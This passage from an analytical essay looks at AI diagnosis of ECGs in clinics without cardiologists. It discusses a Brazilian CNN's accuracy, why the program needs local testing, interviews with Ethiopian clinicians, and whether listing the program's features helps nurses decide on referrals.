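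Abreu and colleagues have since trained a CNN to recognise 66 diagnoses, using 2.7 million of the service's own ECGs. It performs well on common problems, with an AUPRC of 0.95 for atrial fibrillation, but reaches only 0.09 for one rare conduction disorder. At the thresholds they chose, it found 80% of the correct labels, and 63% of the labels it assigned were right. The cardiologist who had read the most test ECGs scored 92% and 82% on the same measures, but had an advantage from helping to set the correct answers. A program this accurate could put urgent cases first in the queue, but it should not replace the cardiologist's report.

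The developers chose a CNN even though the service already has automatic measurements. They use the measurements instead to stop cardiologists from selecting a diagnosis that contradicts them. A service for small clinics can therefore benefit from readable measurements without using them to make the diagnosis.

### Testing a program where it will work

Local testing matters for any model. Abreu and colleagues chose thresholds on one set of the service's ECGs, but for three of the 66 diagnoses, those thresholds detected no true cases in another set from the same service. A program from abroad could do worse. *Assessing Africa's position in the development of AI-enabled ECG devices* (2025) found no African institutions among the main contributors to research on AI and ECGs, so African hospitals will often have to rely on programs developed in other countries.

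A small clinic can't do this testing alone. Each of the Brazilian municipalities records about six ECGs a day on average, and 1.9% of the ECGs in Abreu's data show atrial fibrillation. At those rates, one municipality would need almost two and a half years to collect 100 cases. The whole network collects that many in less than a day, and its cardiologists can supply the correct labels.

Adapting a program may require less data than testing it thoroughly. When Abreu and colleagues trained the CNN on 15,000 patients, it reached an average AUROC of 0.951, compared with 0.978 when trained on the full data, but it became much worse at identifying rare diagnoses. They are releasing the smaller dataset publicly. A country with few ECGs of its own could start from such a model, which weakens the argument that only tree ensembles suit small archives.

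Ethiopia's pilot had been running for about a year at the time of the interviews, and the country was preparing to extend it nationwide. One general practitioner said the program had reduced unnecessary referrals, but this was an impression, not based on a count. The interviews took place in referral and specialised hospitals, but a nurse who headed an intensive care unit thought the program would matter more in general hospitals without cardiologists, provided it made few errors.

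Some of the clinicians wanted 99% accuracy, but accuracy means little for a rare arrhythmia. A hospital should instead ask for a model's sensitivity and the share of its alarms that are correct.

The strongest African evidence comes from a randomised trial in Nigeria of screening for cardiomyopathy (disease of the heart muscle) around childbirth. Screening with AI-enabled ECG devices found twice as many cases as usual obstetric care did, according to *Evaluating the digital health technology landscape in sub-Saharan Africa*. This is good evidence that AI and a simple recording can find patients whom ordinary care misses, but arrhythmias would need their own trial, partly because many come and go and a short recording can miss them.

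### What a nurse can do with an explanation

Suppose a nurse in a clinic without a doctor records an ECG, and the program reports a dangerous ventricular rhythm. The nurse has to decide whether to send the patient on a long journey to hospital. A list of the features the program used helps if the nurse can check them on the trace. One small square on standard ECG paper is 40 ms wide, so a QRS of 160 ms should span four small squares. The nurse can check for irregular beats by marking three R waves on the edge of a sheet of paper and sliding it along the trace. Neither method works for a wavelet coefficient, and colouring part of the trace helps only someone who knows what that part should look like.

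But a nurse can confirm the program's reason and still accept a wrong diagnosis. If CardioForest mistook a long-standing bundle branch block for tachycardia and listed QRS duration as the main reason, the nurse would count four squares, confirm the width, and perhaps trust the alarm more. Only someone who knew that tachycardia requires a fast heart rate would notice the mistake.

In the Siena experiment, trust rose significantly among residents but not among specialists, and in the mammography experiment, wrong suggestions misled inexperienced readers the most. Both results are indirect evidence that a persuasive list could do more harm where nobody has specialist training, but nurses who decide on referrals may behave differently from young doctors reading ECGs. Khalid and colleagues asked only cardiologists to rate their written reports, and cardiologists are best able to notice a bad one.

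One Ethiopian cardiologist valued AI because "there are small findings humans cannot read". If so, staff at a small clinic could not use a list of reasons to check such a finding and would have to rely on the program's record in similar patients.

A nurse may find other information more useful than the reasons for a diagnosis. *Evaluation of AI-enhanced tele-ECG response time and diagnosis* (2025) describes a Brazilian service that sends ECGs to remote cardiologists with help from AI. About 12% of the traces were hard to read at first because of interference, problems with the leads or atrial fibrillation, and the paper calls for better training of local staff. A nurse who is alerted to a loose electrode knows what to fix, and software that gives this alert could be added to either kind of model. The nurse also needs to know how often such alerts are right, how urgent the referral is and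 whom to call.

Where the connection works, as it presumably does most of the time in the Minas Gerais network, a cardiologist can look at the same trace within minutes and discuss it with the clinic. A feature list might then help the cardiologist more than the nurse. Where the connection doesn't work, a trial could measure how much the list helps. Some clinics would receive only the diagnosis and its error rate, and others would also receive the features. The researchers would count correct and mistaken referrals in each group, including cases in which the program was wrong.
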